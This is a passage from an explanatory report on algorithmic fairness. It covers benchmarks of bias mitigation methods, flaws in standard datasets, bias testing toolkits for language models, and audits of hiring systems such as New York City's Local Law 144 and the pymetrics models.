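Reweighing was the most dependable method. It improved both performance and fairness, or achieved a good trade-off, in 77% of cases, and made both worse in 12%. One version of calibrated equalized odds made both worse in 68% of cases. Learning fair representations improved fairness most often (71%), but caused a large loss of performance in 89% of cases. Fairway, which removes ambiguous training examples and then optimises for accuracy and fairness together, achieved the best trade-off more often than any other method, but only in 30% of comparisons.

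A method could also improve the metric it targeted but do poorly on another. When reject option classification was set to equalize selection rates, it worsened both accuracy and the gap in selection rates in only 1.3% of runs, but it worsened both accuracy and the gap in average odds in 22.6%. A team that knows which fairness metric matters for its work can therefore learn more from the results for that metric than from an overall ranking.

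### The trouble with the standard datasets

Both studies used Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, which supply much of the field's evidence. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) deliberately left out German Credit and COMPAS. COMPAS has biased measurements and label leakage, meaning the inputs give away information about the outcome. German Credit covers only 1,000 people from 1973 to 1975, and errors in how it was coded make it impossible to recover each person's sex. Both earlier comparisons used sex as a sensitive attribute in German Credit, so those results may not compare men with women.

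Adult, which dates from 1994, has a less obvious flaw in its income threshold of $50,000. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the original records in *Retiring Adult* and found that this income was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, but the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model can therefore be right about most Black people and women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. A standard logistic regression was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women, whereas models are often less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

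Equalising selection rates reduced accuracy much more when the income threshold was near $25,000 than when it was near $50,000. More than 300 fairness papers had used the Adult dataset, so many published estimates of how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer depend partly on an arbitrary choice of threshold.

Ding and colleagues built folktables, a Python package that creates prediction tasks from newer census surveys, to replace the Adult dataset. Its five original tasks cover income, public health insurance, moving home, employment and commuting time. They include every US state and the years 2014 to 2018, so researchers can check whether a result holds in different places and years. The national income task has about 1.66 million records. Jesus and colleagues report that Aequitas Flow also includes the data.

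The table shows Ding and colleagues' results for predicting income. The gap is the share of white people predicted to have a high income minus the same share for Black people. Ding and colleagues either trained and adjusted one model for the whole country, or trained and adjusted a separate model for each state and combined the results.

| Method | National model: accuracy | National model: gap (points) | State models: accuracy | State models: gap (points) |
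|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| Learning fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Group-specific thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

In the national model, group-specific thresholds nearly eliminated the gap but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Learning fair representations lowered accuracy more and barely changed the gap. The accuracy lost to the thresholds varied by state, from less than one point to nearly five, so a method's trade-off between accuracy and fairness depends on the population.

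Bigger and newer data did not remove the gaps. The difference in true positive rates between white and Black people was 11.5 percentage points in the 1994 data and 14.8 in the 2018 data. The comparison is imperfect because $50,000 was a much more common income in 2018. The new datasets also cover only the United States, and predicting a survey respondent's income is still a stand-in for the decisions that lenders and employers make.

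### Comparing methods on equal terms

Cruz and Hardt used folktables to test whether newer methods improve on post-processing. They argue that earlier comparisons were flawed because methods often started from different underlying models, and because post-processing usually had to equalise error rates exactly while other methods could leave some difference.

Suppose researchers post-process a logistic regression until its error rates are equal across groups, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. Another method, which uses a more powerful type of model, reaches 79% accuracy with a gap of 0.05 between the groups' error rates. The second method looks better, but its advantage may come entirely from the more powerful model rather than from how it reduces bias.

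Unprocessing distinguishes between the two explanations. The researchers keep the rival model's scores, discard its decisions, and choose the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. If accuracy rises to 83%, the rival model's scores were better to begin with. The researchers can then post-process those scores, allowing a gap of 0.05, so that both methods start from the same scores and are held to the same gap.

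Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, 1,000 for each of 11 tests. They combined four types of model with five pre-processing and in-processing methods, and tried 50 random settings for each combination. In each test, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and post-processed it to every level of fairness. It matched or beat all the other models at every level, within the margin of error.

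Models trained with a fairness method still produced the most accurate scores on three of the five main tasks. These methods may have had an advantage because they can use much more computing power. Cruz and Hardt also cite research suggesting that fairness constraints can help a model learn from noisy labels. But once a model had produced good scores, choosing thresholds was enough to reach the best available trade-offs.

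Hardt helped invent the post-processing method that performed best, but the code and results are public and there is a theoretical reason to expect this outcome. If a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates, post-processing them is close to the best possible way to equalise error rates. Standard training methods probably produce such scores on large tables of census data. They may not do so on images or text, which the study did not test. The study also covered only one fairness criterion, equalized odds.

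Cruz and Hardt's findings seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that equalized odds post-processing often reduced performance and had the best trade-off in only 4% of comparisons. But Chen and colleagues used AI Fairness 360's version, which changes yes-or-no predictions and aims for exact equality between groups. Cruz and Hardt used detailed scores, allowed a chosen gap and had far more data. Their result therefore supports post-processing done this way, but not necessarily the version in a given toolkit.

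*Fairness vs Performance* (2026), a more recent comparison, supports the same conclusion. It tried 10,000 pairs of group thresholds on the Adult dataset and got clearly better trade-offs than an in-processing method designed to find them. It adds only a little to the evidence, because it tested only one other method on one flawed dataset. Neither study helps an organisation that is not allowed to use people's group membership when it makes decisions.

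### The levelling-down objection

A method can have the best trade-off in a benchmark and still narrow the gap between groups by making people worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that this is common. Their example is a lung cancer prediction model that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients.

Suppose the model finds 70 of every 100 future cancers in Black patients and 85 of every 100 in white patients. The hospital lowers the threshold for Black patients until the model finds 78, and decides that going further would cause too many false alarms. It could equalise the rates by raising the threshold for white patients until the model finds only 78 of their cancers. The model would then miss seven more of every 100 cancers in white patients, and no Black patient would benefit.

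Equal opportunity requires groups to have the same true positive rate but does not specify how high it should be. Mitigation software usually looks for the most accurate solution that meets this requirement. It does this by changing borderline decisions, because changing them reduces accuracy the least. Some of these decisions are in the better-off group, so the software often lowers that group's rate as well as raising the other's.

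Mittelstadt and colleagues demonstrated the pattern with the toolkits' own example code. When they ran Fairlearn's reductions method on the Adult dataset, equalising true positive rates raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. Reweighing in AI Fairness 360 had a similar effect on the German Credit dataset. They also cite a computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate of every group. A report that gives only the difference between groups would not show these decreases.

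One reply is that a loss to one group is sometimes the only way to help another. If a fund has only 426 scholarships, each extra one for group B means one fewer for group A. People can argue about whether this redistribution is fair, but it isn't pointless. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that do not produce the other group's gains. The cancer example fits that description only if the hospital can follow up everyone the model flags.

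Defenders of parity can also argue that sharing the burden gives decision-makers a reason to improve the model, as Hardt and colleagues do for lenders. This incentive might justify a temporary loss in lending, but it is much harder to justify missed cancers this way. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice, and that researchers do not currently collect the evidence needed to justify it. They do not object to using parity metrics as a warning that something may be wrong.

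Their alternative is a minimum rate constraint, which requires every group to reach a set level but doesn't require the groups to be equal. A hospital could require the model to find at least 80% of cancers in each group. White patients would keep their rate of 85%, and the hospital would have to accept more false alarms among Black patients. Delaney and colleagues present OxonFair's minimum rates as a way of "levelling up".

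Minimum rates also have drawbacks. Raising one group's rate without lowering anyone else's means changing decisions the model is more confident about, so accuracy falls further. It can also require resources that the organisation lacks. In the earlier example, group B needed about 91 more scholarships to reach a true positive rate of 0.80. If the fund has to take them from group A at random, about 73 of the people who lose one would have completed a degree, and group A's rate falls from 0.80 to 0.56, below the fund's own minimum. Changing the thresholds cannot fix this, so the fund needs more money or a better model.

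### Testing for harm on images

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) introduces NH-Fair, a benchmark designed around the levelling-down objection. It tests 13 methods on seven image datasets, including photographs of faces and of skin conditions. For each dataset, the team carefully tuned an ordinary model and chose the version that came closest to the best result seen for each group. They then checked whether each mitigation method helped or harmed either group compared with this model. The project took over 10,000 hours of computing on A100 chips.

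The table counts the datasets on which four of the methods had each effect on new data.

| Method | Both groups gained | Only the worse-off group gained | Both groups lost | Only the better-off group gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment (random changes to training images) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL (learns similar representations across groups) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
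| GapReg (a penalty on the gap) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Most fairness methods did not reliably beat the tuned ordinary model. Delaney and colleagues cite a similar result for in-processing methods from Zong and colleagues' benchmark of medical images. A new method that beats a badly tuned baseline may therefore be no better than ordinary tuning. Tan and colleagues found that fairness was most affected by the choice of optimiser (the algorithm that updates the model during training), the learning rate and the pretrained starting model. They also criticise two earlier benchmarks, FFB and ABCFair. They say FFB did too little tuning and ABCFair, which covers only tabular data, used fixed settings.

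RandAugment was the most successful method, although its inventors did not design it to reduce bias. But its average gap in performance between groups was wider than the ordinary model's on five of the seven datasets, by less than one percentage point each time. GapReg narrowed the gap on five datasets, but usually by making performance worse for both groups. A developer who looked only at the gap would often choose GapReg, but anyone who accepts the levelling-down objection should prefer RandAugment.

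The benchmark also covers large vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Tan and colleagues did not train them on the tasks. On UTKFace, where the task was to identify a person's gender, Gemma 3 27B was more accurate than the tuned ordinary model (97.3% against 92.8%) and had a smaller gap between racial groups (0.9 points against 2.3). On CelebA, where the task was to recognise wavy hair, Llama 4 Scout was less accurate than the ordinary model and had a larger gap between men and women.

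Larger versions of a model were not consistently fairer. The average gap for LLaVA-1.6 rose from 3.9 to 7.3 points between its smallest and largest versions, while for Gemma 3 it fell from 10.5 to 3.2. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how newer ones would perform.

### When the population changes

All these comparisons measure fairness during testing, but the people a system is later used on may differ from those in the test data. Researchers call this distribution shift. Its effect on fairness depends on what has changed and on which metric the developer equalised.

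Suppose the scholarship fund has equalised selection rates at 0.50 by accepting some of group B's rejected applicants at random. The next year, group B's base rate rises from 0.30 to 0.40, but the model classifies completers and non-completers as accurately as before. The fund's rule now selects 54% of group B, so selection rates are no longer equal. If the fund had instead equalised true and false positive rates, those would still be equal, because neither depends on the base rate. But if group B's new applicants come from schools whose grades the model misreads, true and false positive rates can change too, so neither correction is guaranteed to keep its rates equal.

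Ding and colleagues tested how models perform when moved between places and over time. They trained models to predict income in one state, adjusted them to have equal selection rates for Black and white people there, and applied them in the other states. Accuracy and fairness could each improve or worsen unpredictably, and a model that met the fairness criterion in the state where it was trained often violated it elsewhere. Most mitigation attempts in the FairSelect study of stroke patients failed a similar test.

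Time made less difference. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but the gap in selection rates hardly changed, with or without mitigation. This is a weak test, however, because the four years were fairly stable and because predictions about survey respondents do not affect who answers the next survey, whereas a model used to award scholarships can change who applies.

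A vendor that adjusts a model on pooled data from many colleges cannot assume that the model will be fair at each one. A college can check selection rates by group as soon as the model has made its decisions. True positive rates take years to measure because students must first finish or leave, and the college may never learn what happened to applicants it turned away.

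## Toolkits for language models

The toolkits described so far need a decision, a label and a group for each person, but a language model may supply none of them. Suppose the scholarship fund uses a language model to summarise each application for its reviewers. The output is text, so there is no selection rate to compare. Many summaries would be acceptable, so there is no single correct label from which to calculate a true positive rate. The only sign of an applicant's sex may be a name or pronoun in the prompt, the text that the fund gives the model.

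Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *LangFair* that most bias tests for language models use fixed prompts, even though an organisation's own instructions can change how a model responds. Their Python package, also called LangFair, from the American company CVS Health, tests a model on the prompts an organisation uses.

### Embeddings, probabilities and decisions

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and words with related uses tend to have similar embeddings. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) can check, for example, whether male names are closer than female names to words about careers. For each name w, it calculates

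s(w) = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words

and then compares the two sets of names:

d = (average s for male names − average s for female names) / standard deviation of s across all names

If the averages are 0.06 and −0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.05, d is 1.6. A d of 0 would mean no difference. A related test, SEAT, first puts the words into short sentences. Both tests need access to the model's internals. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (Bouchard, 2024) also cites evidence that scores based on embeddings correlate poorly with harm in applications.

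Other tests use the probabilities that a model gives to sentences. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of nearly identical sentences that mention different groups, and its score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable. StereoSet offers three continuations of a text: one stereotyped, one anti-stereotyped and one meaningless. If a model prefers these s, a and u times, *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) gives the main scores as

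stereotype score (SS) = s / (s + a)

language modelling score (LMS) = (s + a) / (s + a + u)

A third score, ICAT, combines them as LMS × min(SS, 1 − SS) / 0.5. If a model makes 540 stereotyped, 420 anti-stereotyped and 40 meaningless choices, its SS is 0.56, its LMS is 0.96 and its ICAT is 0.84. A model that chose at random would have a perfect SS of 0.50, but its LMS and ICAT would be 0.67. A low stereotype score can therefore mean that a model no longer tells meaningful choices from meaningless ones.

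If the fund asks the model for a yes-or-no recommendation instead of a summary, the ordinary group metrics apply again, provided the fund knows each applicant's group. LangFair includes these metrics too.

### A name-swap test

To test the summaries, the fund can take an application from James, change the name to Maria and the pronouns to match, and leave everything else alone. Suppose the model writes:

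- "James is a strong leader who sometimes misses deadlines" (9 words)
- "Maria is a friendly student who works hard but sometimes misses deadlines" (12 words)

One of LangFair's metrics, based on a measure called ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, ignoring gaps. Bouchard recommends masking words that identify the group first, since a summary shouldn't count as different just because it uses the right name. With both names replaced by the same placeholder, the summaries share seven words (the placeholder, "is", "a", "who", "sometimes", "misses" and "deadlines"). The similarity is

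2 × 7 / (9 + 12) = 0.67

Without masking it would be 0.57.

The fund would repeat this for many applications. It also needs a baseline, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If repeated summaries of James's own application have an average similarity of 0.67, changing the name made no measurable difference, but if the average is 0.85, it probably did.

LangFair can also compare how positive the texts are, known as their sentiment. Suppose a sentiment classifier scores four summaries for James at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four for Maria at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. Pairing the scores in order gives differences of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which average to a gap of 0.1. But this comparison would miss the most worrying difference in the example, between "strong leader" and "friendly student", because both phrases are positive.

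Counting words can reveal that pattern. For each stereotyped word, LangFair's co-occurrence bias score divides how often the word appears near male words by how often it appears near female words, then takes the logarithm. The score is the average over all the stereotyped words. If "leader" appears twice as often near male words, it contributes ln 2 = 0.69, and if "caring" appears twice as often near female words, it contributes −0.69. These average to zero, so the fund should look at individual words as well as the average.

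### How much the prompts matter

Bouchard generated about 25,000 responses from each of five models on each of five sets of prompts. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Similarity here compares embeddings of the two responses after a gender swap.

| Prompts | Toxic responses | Stereotyped responses | Similarity | Sentiment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished text likely to elicit toxicity | 18.1% | 8.2% | 0.61 | 0.025 |
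| Unfinished text with low toxicity | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.64 | 0.019 |
| Conversations to summarise | 0.0% | 8.9% | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| Stereotypes to agree or disagree with | 0.4% | 11.8% | 0.65 | 0.043 |
| Open-ended sentences about a man or woman | 0.0% | 7.7% | 0.57 | 0.000 |

A company that tested GPT-4o only on the first set would greatly overestimate how often it produces toxic summaries. Bouchard concludes that results vary more between prompts than between models. That is often true here, but on the first set the share of toxic responses ranged from 18% to 65% across models, a wider spread than GPT-4o's across all five sets.

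He also takes the low similarity in the last row as a sign that models treat the groups systematically differently. The evidence for this is weak because a sentence that begins "The man worked as a..." has many possible endings. Two responses to the same prompt might differ just as much, and the experiment did not compare such responses.

### FairLMs and its checks on the tests

FairLMs, a Python library (version 0.5.0, September 2026), covers more kinds of test than LangFair. *FairLMs* (Zhang, Larionov and colleagues, 2026) describes 33 metrics, 14 mitigation methods and 14 diagnostics. Each component lists the data and access it needs, and the software checks these requirements before running the component. Every result records its settings, so a developer can run the same metrics before and after mitigation.

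The diagnostics examine the test instead of the model. According to the library's *FairLMs* page on PyPI, one compares the mix of groups in a dataset with a reference mix, and another measures how strongly words for groups go together with words for traits. Eight check how the test items are constructed, for example, whether paired sentences differ in grammar. The other four check scoring instruments, such as toxicity classifiers. The software marks a diagnostic as blocked if the user hasn't supplied the data it needs, so that nobody mistakes a missing result for a score of zero.

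The FairLMs paper reports no findings from these diagnostics, but much of the same team had already applied related measures to existing datasets. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that race accounts for about 46% of StereoSet's items and religion for only 4%. A model could therefore improve its overall score without becoming any less biased about religion. The survey also calculates how far StereoSet's mix of topics departs from the US population, but that figure is hard to interpret because each person has a race, a gender and often a religion.

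In CrowS-Pairs, the strongest association was between "Asian" and "poverty". Such links are expected in a dataset of stereotypes, but they matter if a developer trains a model on it. Some associations also rest on little data. In StereoSet, words for religious groups appeared near sentiment words only four times, compared with 438 times for gender.

The toxicity classifier's scores did not differ significantly overall between the paired sentences in CrowS-Pairs. But in pairs about physical appearance, the stereotyped sentence scored 0.24 higher on average, because words such as "overweight" raised the score. A developer who relied on that classifier could mistake an ordinary mention of someone's weight for an insult.

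### FairSense-AgentiX

FairSense-AgentiX, from Canada's Vector Institute, checks individual texts and images for bias. Narayanan, Sekhon and colleagues published a paper on it in October 2026. According to the *FairSense-AgentiX* documentation, a language model plans the analysis, chooses tools such as image captioning, combines the results, and then evaluates and revises its own work. Given a job advert for a "young, energetic developer", the software is meant to return each biased phrase with its type and severity. By default, an analysis passes the software's own quality check if it scores at least 75 out of 100.

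| | FairLMs | LangFair | FairSense-AgentiX |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Models, test datasets and scoring instruments | A model's responses to an organisation's own prompts | A text, an image or a plan for using AI |
| Access needed | Depends on the metric, from internals to predictions | Responses only | The content, and an account with a model provider |
| What it returns | Metrics and diagnostic reports | Metrics for toxicity, stereotypes and group differences | Flagged passages or risks, with explanations |
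| Main weakness | Many metrics need access that commercial services restrict | Several metrics depend on other classifiers | A language model makes the judgement |

LangFair is the best fit for the scholarship summaries because the fund must compare many of them to see that women are described as "friendly" and men as "leaders". FairSense-AgentiX could flag a biased phrase in a single summary. *FairSense-AI* (2025) describes an earlier tool from the same institute and presents it as a complement to AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, which check decisions rather than content.

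### Reducing bias with different levels of access

| Access | What a developer can do |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Tell the model not to rely on stereotypes |
| Decoding | Raise or lower the probability of particular words as the model writes |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples |
| Representations | Change the model's internal values, for instance by removing a pattern that corresponds to gender |

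A fund that uses a commercial model may be able to change only the prompt. One experiment suggests that a simple instruction may do little to reduce bias. *Lost in Translation* (2026) began each test item, in English and French, with a sentence saying that common stereotypes are false. The added sentence changed stereotype scores by less than 0.003 across ten models, whose English scores ranged from 0.521 to 0.552. The test measured how models rate given sentences, so an instruction might have more effect on text they write themselves.

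Fine-tuning requires examples of what the model should prefer. *BiasFreeBench* (2025), which compares four prompting and four training methods on seven models, takes these examples from StereoSet. In direct preference optimisation, one of the training methods, the model sees a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped response to the same text and learns to favour the anti-stereotyped one. A team that trains on StereoSet needs to test on a different dataset, or it will measure only how well the model learned StereoSet. Counterfactual data augmentation, another option, adds copies of training sentences with the groups swapped. *Getting Started*, the guide to FairLangProc, another Python library, classes this as pre-processing.

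Reducing one kind of bias can make others worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four methods to ten models: debiasing prompts, a decoding method, a method that edits the model's weights, and one that changes its internal activations. Performance fell significantly in most runs, and methods aimed at one kind of bias, such as gender, often affected scores for race, religion or profession. Larger models lost less general language ability. A team reducing gender bias should therefore measure other kinds of bias too, and check that the model still writes sensibly.

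### Do stereotype scores predict behaviour?

A stereotype test is useful to the fund only if models that score well on it also write fairer summaries. Recent studies give reason to doubt that they do, because scores change with how researchers ask the question.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, gave seven models about 45,000 prompts across seven tasks. GPT-5.4-mini chose the stereotyped option every time it agreed to decide between groups, but in only 57% of its sentence completions. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the stereotyped option in 16% of its answers about which of two scenarios was more plausible. The researchers, who work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, conclude that safety training suppresses stereotypes on obvious tests but not on subtle ones. Their figures don't fit that pattern well, because the models' answers were 98% stereotyped on average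 when deciding between groups, which is the most obvious test.

This is partly because the score leaves out refusals. GPT-5.4-mini refused 23% of the decision prompts, which is a real protection. Refusals also depended on whether the trait was good or bad. On caste, models refused 8.7% of prompts that asked them to match a group with a negative trait such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with a positive trait such as "pure". A test that used only negative traits would make the models look more careful than they are.

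*Contextual StereoSet* (2026) found that scores also depend on context. Changing the period mentioned from 1990 to 2030 significantly affected the scores of all the leading models it tested. Such tests could be criticised for measuring whether a model knows a stereotype rather than whether it acts on it. The paper responds that if context shifts what a model treats as typical, this can affect its work whatever the model "really" believes.

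Some scores don't even show which way a model leans. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) repeats each question k times, counts the stereotyped answers X, and calculates

B = 2 × |X − k/2| / k

With ten repeats, B is 0.4 whether a model gives seven stereotyped answers or three. A model that answered by tossing a fair coin would average 0.246, so a score above zero isn't evidence of bias. The paper says so and describes B as a measure of how concentrated a model's choices are.

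None of these studies followed a deployed system to see whom it harmed, and Bouchard's prompts also came from academic datasets. The evidence therefore shows that scores often fail to carry over from one test to another, but not how badly they predict behaviour in real use. Even so, a fund has little reason to trust a public benchmark over a test on its own applications.

### When a model is the judge

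Reading 25,000 responses by hand is impractical, so researchers often have a classifier or another language model score them. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) warns that a judge model may share the stereotypes it is supposed to detect, and treats the judge's scores as rough indicators. Bouchard notes that toxicity classifiers are more likely to wrongly flag text that mentions minority groups. He inspected the highest, lowest and borderline scores in his own data and saw no systematic failures, but did not measure the error rate.

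A biased judge can create a gap between groups where none exists, or hide a real one. If a model's responses about two groups are all harmless, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of the responses about one group and 10% about the other, the model will appear to have a bias of eight percentage points.

A related weakness of Kumar and colleagues' study is that GPT-5.4-mini, one of the tested models, also judged the sentence completions, including its own. It scored 57% on that task, well below the average of 82%. The difference may be real, and the researchers checked the judge's reliability, but a model's evaluation of its own output should not be the only source for such a result. The same concern applies to FairSense-AgentiX when it reviews its own analysis.

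Users can test a judge with FairLMs by having it score pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, then averaging the sizes of the score changes. In the library's example, one score rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and another falls from 0.8 to 0.3, so the average change is 0.4. Averaging the signed changes would give −0.1 and hide most of the problem. A person has to check that the paired sentences mean the same thing apart from the group, because the software cannot. The fund should also have people score a sample of summaries for each group without seeing the judge's scores, and compare the two sets of scores before relying on the judge for the rest.

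## Audits of hiring systems in use

Employers seldom learn how the applicants they rejected would have done in the job, so audits of hiring systems rarely compare true positive rates. They compare selection rates instead, and most use a test that American regulators wrote in 1978.

### The four-fifths rule and its significance test

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work, applies the four-fifths rule by comparing each group with the most selected one. An impact ratio below 0.8 points to "adverse impact". The ratio is only half of the test. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, also apply the other half, which checks whether chance could explain the gap:

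p = (s₁ × n₁ + s₂ × n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and n₁ are the selection rate and number of applicants for the group with the higher selection rate, s₂ and n₂ are the same figures for the other group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. Adverse impact requires a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96, which corresponds to the usual 5% significance level.

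The scholarship model has a ratio of 0.63 and a z of 0.185/0.032 = 5.8, so it fails both the ratio test and the significance test. With a tenth as many applicants and the same selection rates, z would be only 1.8, and the gap would not be statistically significant. Conversely, a company that selects 60% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 50% of 10,000 from another has a z of 14, so the gap is certainly real, but its ratio of 0.83 passes the ratio test.

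A finding of adverse impact can start an investigation, but it does not show that the employer broke the law. In the investigation, the employer may answer that the selection method is job-related and necessary for the business.

### New York City's bias audit

New York City made employers publish these ratios. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for hiring or promotion, if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. *Artificially Inevitable* (New York City Public Advocate, 2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country. *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026), an audit company's summary, lists the main duties, which have applied since July 2023. Employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days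 before using the tool. Fines start at $500.

The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The audit doesn't test whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

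Few employers have published audits of their hiring systems. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports that only 5% of the 391 employers examined by Wright and colleagues (2024) had posted one. Of the posted audits, 96% gave impact ratios above 0.8.

Each employer decides for itself whether its software falls under the law, so some of the 391 employers that Galdón-Clavell calls "covered" may not be. An employer that posts nothing may use no such tool, may believe that its recruiters make the real decisions, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. The 96% comes from about 20 employers that chose to publish. An employer with a bad result has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to it, so the figure is weak evidence about hiring software in general.

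The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged this enforcement "ineffective". The department struggled most to spot violations when employers disclosed no use of AI and posted no audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) from the compliance website RiskTemplate. These counts are of instances rather than companies, so they do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

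Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained more money, more staff, a research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, names algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. More staff will help only if the department examines employers that have not already come forward.

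### The pymetrics models

Pymetrics, a company that had done much of what critics ask of a vendor, sold hiring models based on 16 online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model recommended candidates who scored above 0.5. A recommendation therefore depended on whether a candidate played like current staff, which is only a proxy for whether they would do the job well.

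pymetrics published its own fairness toolkit, audit-AI, and accepted the EEOC's standard as the one its models should meet. It also set out to remove bias from each model it produced. In 2021 Wilson and colleagues inspected seven of the models in a study that pymetrics funded, and found that the company had indeed constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Two years later, the company's own researchers compared selection rates across all applications and found no gap that would call for scrutiny under US law.

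Bommasani and colleagues then obtained records of models in use, which the 2021 study had not examined. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics could review the paper before publication to protect confidential information but could not veto it.

The pooled figures agreed with the company's. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The results were different when the researchers tested each position separately, excluding positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

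| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The last column uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to allow for the number of tests. The correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k divided by the number of tests, and counts the first k results as significant. With 772 positions, the 100 results with the smallest p-values would count as significant if the hundredth p-value were at most 0.0065. Under the Bonferroni correction, each would need a p-value of at most 0.00006. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict, but on average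 up to about 5% of the results it counts as significant will be false positives. The uncorrected column matters too, because an employer or regulator who looks at a single position is running only one test.

The affected positions received 39,986 applications from Black candidates, about 26% of all applications from that group, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. The figure for Asian applicants is higher, at 29,320, because many more of them applied.

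The method compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, so chance inflates some of the gaps, and the correction does not address this. But chance would also produce false alarms for Hispanic and white applicants, and hardly any of their positions remain in the last column. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results for Black and Asian applicants.

About 60% of the applicants did not state their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected applications. They are probably right about the totals, but the share of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than reported if applicants who withhold their race differ from those who state it.

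The study can't show why models built to avoid adverse impact produced it. The constraint may have held for the people in the company's test data but not for later applicants, as happened when researchers moved models between states or hospitals. No one knows how the same models would have performed without the constraint, which may have prevented many more failures than the 82 that remained.

### How pooling hides adverse impact

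The simplest way an audit can miss a disparity in one position is by pooling it with others. Suppose a vendor screens for ten equally popular positions. Nine of them select 60% of both groups, and the tenth selects 60% of group A and 30% of group B. Across all ten, group B's selection rate is 57%, and the impact ratio is 0.95.

Pooling can also hide a problem that exists in every position. In this invented example, a vendor screens for two jobs.

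| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80/100 = 80% | 180/300 = 60% | 0.75 |
| Analyst | 150/300 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% | 0.60 |
| Both together | 230/400 = 57.5% | 210/400 = 52.5% | 0.91 |

Both jobs show adverse impact against group B, with z-values of 3.6 and 3.5. The pooled ratio passes easily, and the pooled gap isn't statistically significant (z = 1.4). Three-quarters of group B applied for the warehouse job, which was easier to get, and in the pooled figures this almost offsets their lower selection rates in both jobs. Pooling had the opposite effect in the Berkeley admissions data described earlier.

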